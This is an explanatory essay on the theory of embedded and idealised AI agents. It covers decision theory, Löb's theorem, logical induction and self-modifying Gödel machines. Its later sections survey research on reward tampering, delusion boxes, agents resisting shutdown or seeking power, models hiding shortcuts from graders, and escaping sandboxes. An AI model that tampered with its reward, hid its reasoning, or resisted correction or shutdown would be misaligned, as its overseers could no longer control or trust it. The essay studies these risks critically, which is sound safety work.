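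A grain of truth is also not enough if the players don't know which game they are in. Suppose the first player in matching pennies, who wins when the coins match, always repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the time but could win every time by always playing heads. The second could also win every time, by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. If both have dogmatic priors that make them expect disaster if they deviate, neither learns that it could do better. Leike and colleagues proved that agents that explore by Thompson sampling approach an equilibrium, even in unknown games.

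The 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players in a known game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, supplies the missing proof.

### Agents that resemble each other

A reflective oracle lets an agent predict others as powerful as itself, but the agent still treats its own choice as separate from theirs. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues drop this assumption in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes, including itself. As in joint AIXI, an agent's action is evidence about the world, including other agents that work similarly.

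Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. An agent that believes there is a 90% chance its copy will make the same choice has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 from defecting. It therefore cooperates, and would do so as long as it thought the chance of a match was above two-thirds.

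This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, whereas causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. A causal theorist would defect here, because the agent's choice has no effect on the copy, and defecting yields 1 more whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues use the evidential theory in their framework because it allows new forms of cooperation and because it fits current AI models, which estimate what usually follows an action and do not easily separate causes from correlations. The first reason is persuasive only to someone who already thinks the agent should count its copy's likely response as a benefit of cooperating. The second is about convenience and does not show that the evidential choice is rational. However, two evidential agents would each get 3, while two causal agents would each get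 1.

The paper also argues that simplicity favours such reasoning. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because part of the code can serve both. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, under a Solomonoff-style prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. But the amount could be tiny, whereas the agent in the example cooperates only if it expects a match more than two-thirds of the time.

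If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, they approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. These beliefs could still be wrong about situations that never come up, so the agents respond to their true similarities only under further conditions.

Joint AIXI was not among its own hypotheses. To avoid this, Meulemans and colleagues use either reflective oracles or a new predictor, the reflective universal inductor, which the programs among its hypotheses can query. They proved that such an inductor exists, but it covers all computable universes, so by Putnam's argument no computer can run it exactly.

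### Five dollars or ten

An agent that predicts its own actions may become certain of what it will do, and then it has trouble working out what would happen if it did something else. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain it won't take an action, this calculation becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent to give every action a probability above zero.

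Agents that reason by proof can run into something worse than an undefined number. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the rules of the situation. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

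Demski and Garrabrant show that, with enough time to search, this agent always takes the $5. The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable" in some system that includes basic arithmetic. Then, for any statement P,

if the system proves □P → P, it also proves P.

A system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

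1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will eventually find the proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the 10. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. The system can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.
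5. The agent finds this proof and takes the 5.

The agent correctly proves that it gets nothing if it takes the $10, but that is true only because it never takes the $10. More thinking doesn't help, since a shorter search might have missed the proof and left the agent with $10.

The agent's rule treats the two actions a little unequally, because it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent could search for any proof about what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. It would get the $10 in this simple case. But misleading proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer as the situation becomes harder to analyse, while other proofs do. In a complicated enough situation, the agent finds a misleading proof first.

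Another suggestion is to make the agent slightly uncertain about its own action, giving every possible action some probability, since a real computer can malfunction. Its probabilities are then well defined but may still be unreasonable. For example, a robot that always turns left might believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably crash as well. It would then avoid turning right for a reason unrelated to what is on the right.

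A better remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at a moment it can't predict, and learn from the results. This works if the agent faces similar choices many times and nobody else is predicting it. In Demski and Garrabrant's counterexample, an interviewer can read the code of an applicant for a security guard job. She might still get the job despite a rare, random theft, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may excuse it as a one-off. She would learn from these experiments that stealing benefits her, but if she adopted it as a policy, the interviewer would see this in her code and reject her.

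Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody has a satisfactory account of what an embedded agent should mean by "what would happen if I did something else". Unlimited computation does not provide one. They do not expect future machines to be unable to pick up a $10 bill. People manage it without any theory, and AIXI has no difficulty because its hypotheses treat its actions as inputs from outside.

### Prices for unproved statements

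The agents with reflective oracles know every logical consequence of what they believe, as AIXI does. Standard probability theory requires this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of about 10%. This is logical uncertainty, which more thinking can reduce without new observations.

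"Logical Induction" treats beliefs as prices. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, the reasoner sets a price for each share, equal to its current probability for the statement, while a slow theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell based on the day's prices. It exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited.

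A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n is polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable reasoner can meet this criterion and that many other good properties follow from it.

For example, suppose the reasoner kept pricing statements such as "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents. About one in ten is true, so a trader who bought them all would gain about 5 cents per share on average, and the total profit would grow without limit. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, as long as no efficient method predicts the digits. Similarly, if an efficient program produces a list of true theorems, the reasoner learns to price each new one near $1, perhaps long before anyone could prove it. Otherwise a trader could buy these shares cheaply and wait for the proofs.

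*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the abridged version, describes how the reasoner handles questions about itself. Consider the statement "on day n, the price of this statement will be below 50 cents". A price of 20 cents would make it true and so worth $1, while a price of 80 cents would make it false and worth nothing. Over a series of such statements, the price approaches 50 cents. The reasoner also handles Turing's halting problem as well as anyone could hope. Given an efficiently produced list of programs that never stop, it learns not to expect them to stop within any time limit that a program can compute, even if nobody can prove they never stop.

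Logical induction does not need unlimited computation, which makes it an advance on theories that do, but it is still far too slow to use. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that takes, and its beliefs as a whole become logically consistent only in the limit, after infinitely many days. The reasoner also makes no decisions, even about which questions to consider. Garrabrant and colleagues do not know whether it has sensible beliefs about what would follow from something false, and the agent with the $5 and $10 bills needs such beliefs.

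### Trusting a successor

An embedded agent can change its own code or build a better agent to replace it. Suppose the robot's planning software takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. The manufacturer offers new software that follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs much faster. The old software has to decide whether installing the new software is safe.

The old software can't check every action the new software will ever take. If it could, it wouldn't need the new software. Instead, it should be able to reason that the new software acts only on proofs, and that whatever the axioms prove is true. But Löb's theorem restricts the second step. Let P be "pouring bleach into the fish tank is safe". If the old software could prove "if our axioms prove P, then P is true", then by Löb's theorem it could prove P. The same holds for every other action, so software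 that could prove this principle in general could also prove that every action is safe.

The old software can therefore prove that the new software's proofs are reliable only for actions that the old software can already prove safe. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle. The old software could approve a successor with weaker axioms, since a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor would need an even weaker one, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

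Accepting the successor without proof causes a different problem. Suppose the robot has to replace the battery in a smoke alarm, and any day will do. If it assumes that tomorrow's software will do whatever is necessary, it can leave the job until tomorrow. Tomorrow's software can make the same assumption, so the robot never changes the battery. Demski and Garrabrant know how to avoid both problems only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that aims for a good enough result instead of the best.

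Unlimited computation does not remove the obstacle, because Löb's theorem applies however long the software searches for proofs. Replacing proof with probability helps more. Roughly speaking, if a logical inductor learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives the statement at least about 90% now. This holds only if the information about its later probability is slightly imprecise. With exact information, the inductor could outguess its later self on statements that refer to their own probability. This trust covers only the inductor's later beliefs, and trusting a successor's actions also requires a theory of decisions.

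### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which predates this work, describes the best-known design for a machine that rewrites itself by proof. The program starts with an ordinary policy, a proof searcher, and axioms about its hardware, rewards, environment and own code. The searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now would bring more expected reward than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, the program switches. The new code can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

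Schmidhuber proved that each switch is optimal in a certain sense. The machine switches only after proving that switching now is better than keeping its current program and continuing to search, which might turn up something better later. So if its axioms are true, it can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

The guarantee covers only improvements that the machine can prove. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore all others, even with unlimited computation, and that in some environments it would never find an acceptable rewrite. The Löbian obstacle suggests that the improvements it must ignore include some of the most valuable ones. The machine may be able to prove that a faster multiplication routine gives the same answers as the old one, but proving the value of a new proof searcher is much harder if the benefit depends on the truth of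 what that searcher later proves.

Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much either. But people can often make progress without proof. An engineer who wants to know whether new cleaning software works better can install it in 100 flats and compare the results. These may be good enough evidence to act on, even though they prove nothing about the next flat. A Gödel machine could use such evidence only if its axioms already described how flats vary, and nobody has axioms like that for most of the world.

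## What unsafe behaviour does the theory predict in general agents?

An agent that is part of its world can affect the device that measures its reward. If it chooses actions only by the reward it predicts, it may prefer altering the device to doing the task. For similar reasons, it can have a motive to stay switched on and to stop people from interfering. Theorists have derived versions of these predictions for idealised agents, but researchers disagree about how far they apply to trained systems.

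### The indestructible box

MIRI, an institute that studies the theory of AI safety, describes a box that displays a picture and questions about it, then prints a score for the answers. With enough computing power, a version of AIXI that limits program length could learn to score very well.

The box has to be indestructible because the agent searches for the plan with the highest predicted score, regardless of how the plan produces that score. If the agent can open the box and make it print the maximum every time, it will very likely choose that plan.

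Suppose a scale in the cleaning robot's bin measures the dirt. A day's cleaning raises the reading by 200 grams, while rewiring the scale raises it to 5,000. A search that selects the action with the highest predicted reading will select the rewiring. This is reward tampering, raising the reward signal by altering the process that produces it, without doing the intended task.

A chess program cannot plan such a rewiring, because its plans contain only legal moves. The robot can plan it only if it knows that a scale produces its reward, that a wire connects the scale to its computer, and that its arm can reach the wire. A general agent might learn all this for good reasons, such as repairing itself. The risk therefore depends more on how much of the world the robot can model than on how well it cleans.

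Even narrow systems can exploit a badly chosen reward by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a boat-racing program that earned a high score by going in circles but lost the race. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions a simulated agent that lost reward for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. These programs found their tricks by accident, and training reinforced them. A general agent could work out a trick in advance and use it the first time it had the chance, so earlier tests might show nothing wrong.

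### Agents that control their own inputs

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), gave several idealised agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program that turns the real observation into the one it will receive. According to *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

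An agent that maximises reward will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r be the reward per step it expects from honest work if the box does exist. The box pays 1, the maximum. In the worst case, an agent that tries to use a box that isn't there gets nothing, when honest work would have earned 1. Using the box is therefore worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P). The box wins if

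P > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work yields a reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box once P is above two-thirds. If honest work yields 0.9, P has to be above 0.91. Raising the reward for honest work delays the switch but does not prevent it, unless that reward is the maximum.

An agent with a goal instead of a reward signal may switch even earlier. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay, and the agent judges success by its observations. If the box can fake success in 3 steps and real success takes 10, the agent uses the box once P is above 1/128. An agent that tries to predict its observations also uses the box, to make them predictable.

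The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge by looking for observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be best suited to AGI. I doubt that seeking knowledge makes an agent safe. A robot that wants only knowledge might take the furniture apart to see what is inside, and it would have no reason to clean the floors.

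Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code is either intact or replaced by a trivial program that always receives a reward of 0. An agent with the delusion box gets a reward of 1 for as long as its code is intact, so it maximises its reward by keeping its code intact. The agent can fake its reward and still see the rest of the world accurately, so it can watch for threats. Ring and Orseau present most of this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and their agents are incomputable.

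One repair is to make the agent judge predicted futures by its present reward rule instead of the signal it will receive later. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the rule, because a dirty flat still counts as dirty under the present one. But this does not protect the information the rule depends on. For example, if the rule uses images from the robot's camera to assess the flat, the robot can cover the lens.

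### What the reward refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the robot cannot learn from observation whether its reward is only a sign of what its owners want. It could be getting rewards for dirt in the bin or for whatever the scale reports, and both hypotheses fit its history equally well because they make the same predictions as long as the scale works. The robot can test which is right by tampering with the scale once and seeing whether the reward arrives.

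This experiment can be worthwhile even if the robot thinks it will probably fail. Suppose cleaning gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Tampering gives 1 per step if reward depends on the scale's report and 0 if it depends on the dirt, and the robot can undo the tampering after one step. Even if the robot assigns only a 1% probability to the scale hypothesis, tampering once and continuing only if it works has a higher expected reward than cleaning when more than 99 steps remain. With fewer steps left, the robot should keep cleaning. This is why myopia, or planning only a short way ahead, is one of the remedies the paper discusses.

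If the tampering works, the agent has a reason to protect it from interruption. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review the argument that AIXI and similar agents would seek arbitrary power to intervene in their own reward. More resources might always make an interruption slightly less likely. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

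Besides ambiguous rewards, this conclusion requires that the agent give the scale hypothesis some weight, lose little by running the experiment, care about very small risks to its reward, and be able to defeat people who try to stop it. In his follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen limits the claim to systems capable of taking over the world and does not expect human-level AI to be an existential threat by itself.

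### When an agent prefers to be off

An idealised agent may resist being switched off if its rewards are positive but not if they are negative, even though the choice of sign is arbitrary. Solomonoff's probabilities for the next observation add up to slightly less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, and proves that an agent using these probabilities behaves as if death were a state with a reward of 0 forever.

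Suppose the robot has ten steps left and receives a reward of 0.6 per step. Driving off the top of the stairs would destroy it. Staying on is worth 6 and driving off is worth 0, so it avoids the stairs. If we subtract 1 from every reward, each step gives −0.4 and staying on is worth −4. Driving off is still worth 0, so the robot drives off. The subtraction changes its choice because the value of death stays at 0. Normally, all policies would lose the same amount, so the choice would stay the same.

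Martin and colleagues proved this for an agent that knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain death. The agent takes that action if all rewards are negative and avoids it if none are. The proof sets aside cases in which every action is worth 0. Designers can avoid the accident by adding an explicit "off" state and choosing its reward.

An agent that has to learn about its environment makes a different mistake. It can underestimate its risk of dying, because it never observes its own death. Suppose AIXI considers two worlds equally likely, and they are identical except that one has a 10% chance of killing it at each step. If it survives 20 steps, it lowers the dangerous world's probability to about 11%, even if that world is the real one. Martin and colleagues proved that, on the path AIXI takes, its estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero. It can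 still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what optimal agents tend to do when we don't know their rewards. Suppose the robot can end up permanently in one of five states: switched off, or parked in one of four rooms. There are 120 ways to assign any five different rewards to these states, one to each, and "off" gets the highest reward in 24 of them. In the other 96, a robot that maximises its long-run average reward avoids being switched off.

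Turner and colleagues proved a general version for environments with finitely many states. Under certain symmetry conditions, if one action leads to more possible long-run outcomes than another, then for at least half of the ways of rearranging any set of rewards, the action with more outcomes is at least as good. They also defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V(s, γ) − R(s)],

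where V is the best total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, γ is the discount factor, and E averages over possible reward functions. This is roughly the average reward per step that the agent could get in the future if it did its best. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. A state where the robot can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

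This shows that an agent can avoid shutdown without anything like a human survival instinct. But the theorems cover only optimal policies in environments the agent can fully observe. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but did not prove it.

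Thorstad mainly objects to counting rearrangements of an agent's values. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, which he values most, or to rob, blackmail or murder her. Of the 24 ways to rearrange his values, 18 favour a crime, but this does not show how likely he is to commit one. Training does not pick an agent's values by shuffling them either. The No Free Lunch theorems have the same limitation because they count every function equally.

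He also turns the argument around by replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a network of 1,000 harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In the example with four rooms, 1,000 of the 1,004 possible resting places are in Dreamland, so about 99.6% of rearrangements favour going there. If the counting argument is good, engineers have an easy way to steer agents into harmless states. But if agents would treat all of Dreamland much like being off, counting states is a poor guide to what they will do.

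I think this objection works against the counting argument but not against a simpler one. A robot rewarded only for cleaning gets no reward while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on, regardless of what other reward functions would favour. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This doesn't show that the robot would do anything to stay on. Thorstad points out that money is useful for most of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank. To predict a catastrophe, one also has to show that an agent's other values would not restrain it.

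### Do trained systems pursue reward?

All these results assume that the agent maximises a reward or some other specified goal, which a trained model may not do. Alexander Turner, who led the work on keeping options open, raised this objection in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". In training, reward changes the model's weights so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely. If the robot earned rewards only by vacuuming, training strengthened its tendency to vacuum. It may end up pursuing clean floors, a full bin or the sound of the motor, and ignore the scale's wiring.

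Thorstad describes a simple example of an agent that learned the wrong goal. Researchers trained it to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Such an agent can still be dangerous, but its behaviour depends on the goal it learned, which the theorems about reward do not predict.

Whether an agent tries to prevent human override also depends on how it is trained. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose actions a human can override. Some standard agents ignore the possibility of being overridden, so they have no reason to prevent it.

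Cohen replies that no agent can be extremely good at earning reward across many settings without trying to earn it. For example, to do well at a series of new video games, each played 50 times, an agent has to find out what produces reward in each game and then act on that knowledge. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy in training to consider it elsewhere. Those who hold that reward is not the target point out that people learn from dopamine but mostly don't try to maximise it. Cohen answers that people also have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, so they are not a good guide to systems trained by reward alone.

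His reply shows that a very capable agent must be able to look for the source of its reward. It is less convincing on whether the agent would do so everywhere. GPT-6 Astra worked out how to win unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but trying to win a game is different from trying to control the computer that records the score. Cohen's point about innate drives may also apply to language models, because they first learn from human writing and so have tendencies that did not come from reward.

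Some trained models do game their grading, but this alone does not settle the dispute. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, so the boat-racing program could have ended up going round in circles without any internal representation of the score.

Hidden cheating would also have more than one possible explanation. Suppose engineers accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, and the model kept taking shortcuts but stopped mentioning them. It might have learned to hide them to score well, or training might only have strengthened the habit of not mentioning them. Researchers could test these explanations by giving a model a way to raise its score that training had never reinforced and seeing whether the model uses it.

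In his own test, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that a model can understand what people mean by a badly worded goal, but an answer in a conversation is a poor test of what an agent would do under pressure to score well.

### Deferring to a mentor

If a reward maximiser is dangerous mainly when it tries something new, designers could make it avoid novelty. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an AIXI-like agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior includes worlds with rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and a great deal to lose. A mentor, which can be a person or a trusted program, takes over whenever the agent's expected value (a discounted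 average of future rewards) falls to −1 or below. If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough for the mentor to take over.

The fear comes from the same kind of world that kept AIXI from exploring under a dogmatic prior. For any event E that has not yet happened, some program behaves exactly like the real world until E happens and then pays −L forever. Nothing the agent has seen counts against this program. If E is easy to describe, the program is short and has a lot of weight. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if

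L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the reward-maximising part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. Here K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. If E is "the robot has opened the scale's casing" and no mentor ever opens it, the robot won't either.

The protection requires a larger L as E becomes harder to describe. If recognising E takes 20 bits, L has to be about a million, even ignoring C. Ebtekar and Cohen's upper limit on the expected number of safety takeovers is proportional to L. For that L, with γ = 0.99 and a real world that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 7 billion steps. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the limit.

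The agent also has to learn from its mentors, so they take over at random times. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that it eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. But on the schedule in their proof, again with γ = 0.99, a mentor is in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and still about 4% of the time around the trillionth. Cohen and Hutter's earlier pessimistic agent, published in 2020, also deferred to a mentor, but they did not prove how quickly it would catch up.

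The agent has other drawbacks. It is incomputable, and it avoids good novelties along with bad ones. If a cure for a disease is easy to recognise and beyond the mentors' abilities, the agent may be unable to produce it. The guarantee does not cover anything the mentors do first, so it is only as good as they are. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

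### Making shutdown the goal

Martin and colleagues suggested deliberately using the effect of negative rewards. An agent that preferred to be off would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledged that such an agent would also be a safety risk, and that it would be difficult to give it a safe way to destroy itself.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea by giving the AI a primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of doing useful work if it can't manage that. The AI runs inside two sandboxes, which are barriers between it and the rest of the world. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would be enough to escape it and reach an off switch just outside. For example, the off switch could be a website that shuts the AI down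 if anyone visits it. An AI that gained free access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into visiting websites for it, could then get itself shut down immediately.

Unlike an ordinary tripwire, this one gives the AI no reason to avoid it. But the AI might choose a destructive way to shut itself down, or first build other systems to keep anyone from turning it back on. Its operators might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI went back to work, which would defeat the purpose of the tripwire. People might also come to depend on an AI that later reached the switch and shut itself down.

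The design also depends on the AI having the goal its designers intended, so the objection about reward applies here too. Conitzer gives the example of a model whose earlier training taught it to complete every objective it receives. Such a model might delay shutting down until it had finished its other work as well as possible, and make major changes in the world along the way.

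## Why is foundational research argued to matter for safety?

Foundational research is work on what general reasoning and goal pursuit are in principle, before and apart from any particular design. The best-known argument that safe AGI depends on it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000. Nate Soares, who ran the institute at the time, set out the argument for MIRI in 2015. In outline, it goes like this:

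1. A powerful search for solutions often finds ones that its designers did not foresee.
2. Tests cover only the conditions that the designers thought of, so testing alone cannot show that a smarter-than-human system is safe.
3. The designers therefore also need to understand how the search works and why it should produce only acceptable solutions.
4. If nobody could write a program for a problem even with unlimited computing power, the missing ingredient is a concept and not a faster computer.
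5. Making a machine reliably pursue even a very simple goal in the real world is a problem of this kind.
6. People have often found such concepts decades before anyone could use them, and the concepts then helped with many different designs.
7. Researchers should therefore look for the missing concepts now, before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI.

Soares wanted researchers to choose problems that mathematics can already make progress on, that ordinary AI research will probably neglect, and that people must solve before they can safely leave the rest to machines. He conceded that theory is only part of the task, since knowing how to build a safe system does not help if people build a different one.

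### The circuit that became a radio

Soares's evidence about search is an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, that would run at 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he wanted a circuit without one. He plugged ten transistors into a board of programmable switches. An evolutionary algorithm then tried different switch settings and recombined the ones that scored best.

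In early runs that rewarded only oscillation, the algorithm made no progress, because transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. With this change, 10 of 20 runs came within 1% of the target rate. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had picked up radio waves from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the board as an aerial, and amplified them. The radio signal was steady enough to pass for an oscillation during each 2-millisecond measurement.

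The real oscillators had strange dependencies too. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. When the researchers swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the oscillation rate changed by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray electrical effects they expected did not oscillate.

Soares misremembers the algorithm's avoidance of capacitors as a surprise, when it was the purpose of the experiment. The radio also resulted partly from a badly chosen score, since Layzell had decided to reward noise, and a better score might have prevented it. The soldering iron is a better example for Soares, because no engineer would have thought to list it among the conditions to test.

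However, Layzell's team discovered the radios by connecting an oscilloscope. This was also a kind of test, and it needed no new theory. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that a high score is not enough and someone should examine how a system gets it.

Testing has a second weakness, which matters more for AI than for circuits. Suppose the cleaning robot does nothing dangerous in 1,000 days of testing. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out only failure rates above about 0.3% a day, so a company with 10,000 such robots could still see up to 30 dangerous acts daily. Even that limit holds only if later days resemble the test days. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. Developers can't safely test a very powerful AI in such situations, so they have to infer how it would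 behave there from how it behaves in safer ones.

This inference does seem to require some understanding beyond test scores. Soares's argument does not establish whether that understanding would be a general theory of agents or detailed knowledge of one particular network.

### A planet-sized computer and a simple goal

Soares tests for a missing concept by asking whether we could solve a problem by brute force. He imagines a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet, factories and laboratories. The task is to program it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. To keep the problem simple, he ignores what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. In 2015 nobody knew how to write this program.

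The program would have to do roughly three things:

1. Build a model of the world from its observations.
2. Use the model to predict what each possible plan would lead to.
3. Count the diamond in each predicted future and carry out the plan that leads to the most.

With unlimited computing power, the first step looks easy, because the machine could try every program and keep those that reproduce its observations, as AIXI does. But a program can predict every camera image correctly without containing anything recognisable as an atom. One program might keep a list of atoms and their positions, while another stores the same facts in a scrambled form, and both would predict the images equally well. To count diamond, the machine has to find what represents carbon in each program, and there is no general rule for doing so.

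An agent that maximises reward avoids this difficulty, because its programmers know exactly where the reward appears in its input. They could attach a diamond detector to the Jupiter-sized computer and reward it for a high reading. But this brings back the problem of reward tampering, since the plan with the highest reading would probably involve altering the detector.

Suppose the programmers instead require every world model to list atoms by element, and write a function that counts the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. This works until the machine finds through experiments that a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons predicts better. The new model has no entries labelled "carbon", so the function returns zero for every plan and the machine has no reason to prefer one plan to another. If the programmers forbid the new model, the machine has to keep using one that predicts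 less well. A person would notice that a nucleus with six protons is what she used to call carbon, and would go on wanting the same thing. Soares observes that people start with everyday things such as rocks and other people, and later work down to atoms and particles without ever being sure that they have reached the most basic level, and he wanted an algorithm that does the same.

Soares divides the open problems of AI into those we could solve with enough computing power and those we could not solve even then. In his view, most AI researchers worked on the first kind, and MIRI chose the second. MIRI's work on logical induction and Löb's theorem followed the same approach.

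Language models have changed the diamond problem since 2015. A current model has learned what diamond is, and that carbon has six protons, without anyone writing a definition for it. An engineer could therefore ask a language model to judge how much diamond each predicted future contains. But the Jupiter-sized computer would search an enormous number of plans for the one with the highest score. If the model badly misjudged only one plan in a billion, it would still misjudge a thousand in a trillion. If it overrated any of those enough, the search would choose an overrated plan over every plan scored accurately. Language models have supplied much of the concept of diamond, but an exhaustive search needs a version with almost no exploitable errors.

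### Did theory come first in the past?

Soares's main historical example is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a touring chess-playing machine, was a hoax, and he worked out how a person could hide inside. But he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from another. Claude Shannon answered this argument in 1950 with a paper on how to program a computer to play chess. He estimated that perfect play by minimax would require checking about 10^120 possible games, and almost half a century passed before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Soares argues that someone with only Poe's understanding would not have been ready to write even a bad chess program.

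Chess fits his argument well because Deep Blue approximated the ideal method, but it may be a misleadingly easy case. The rules of chess define the goal completely, whereas nobody can state the diamond goal in terms the machine can use.

Turing is another example. He and Alonzo Church worked out what a machine can compute in 1936, before electronic computers existed. Their theory explained what all such machines have in common and what none of them can do, but it wasn't necessary for building one. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose calculating machine about a century earlier, and the German engineer Konrad Zuse finished a programmable computer in 1941, apparently without knowing Turing's paper.

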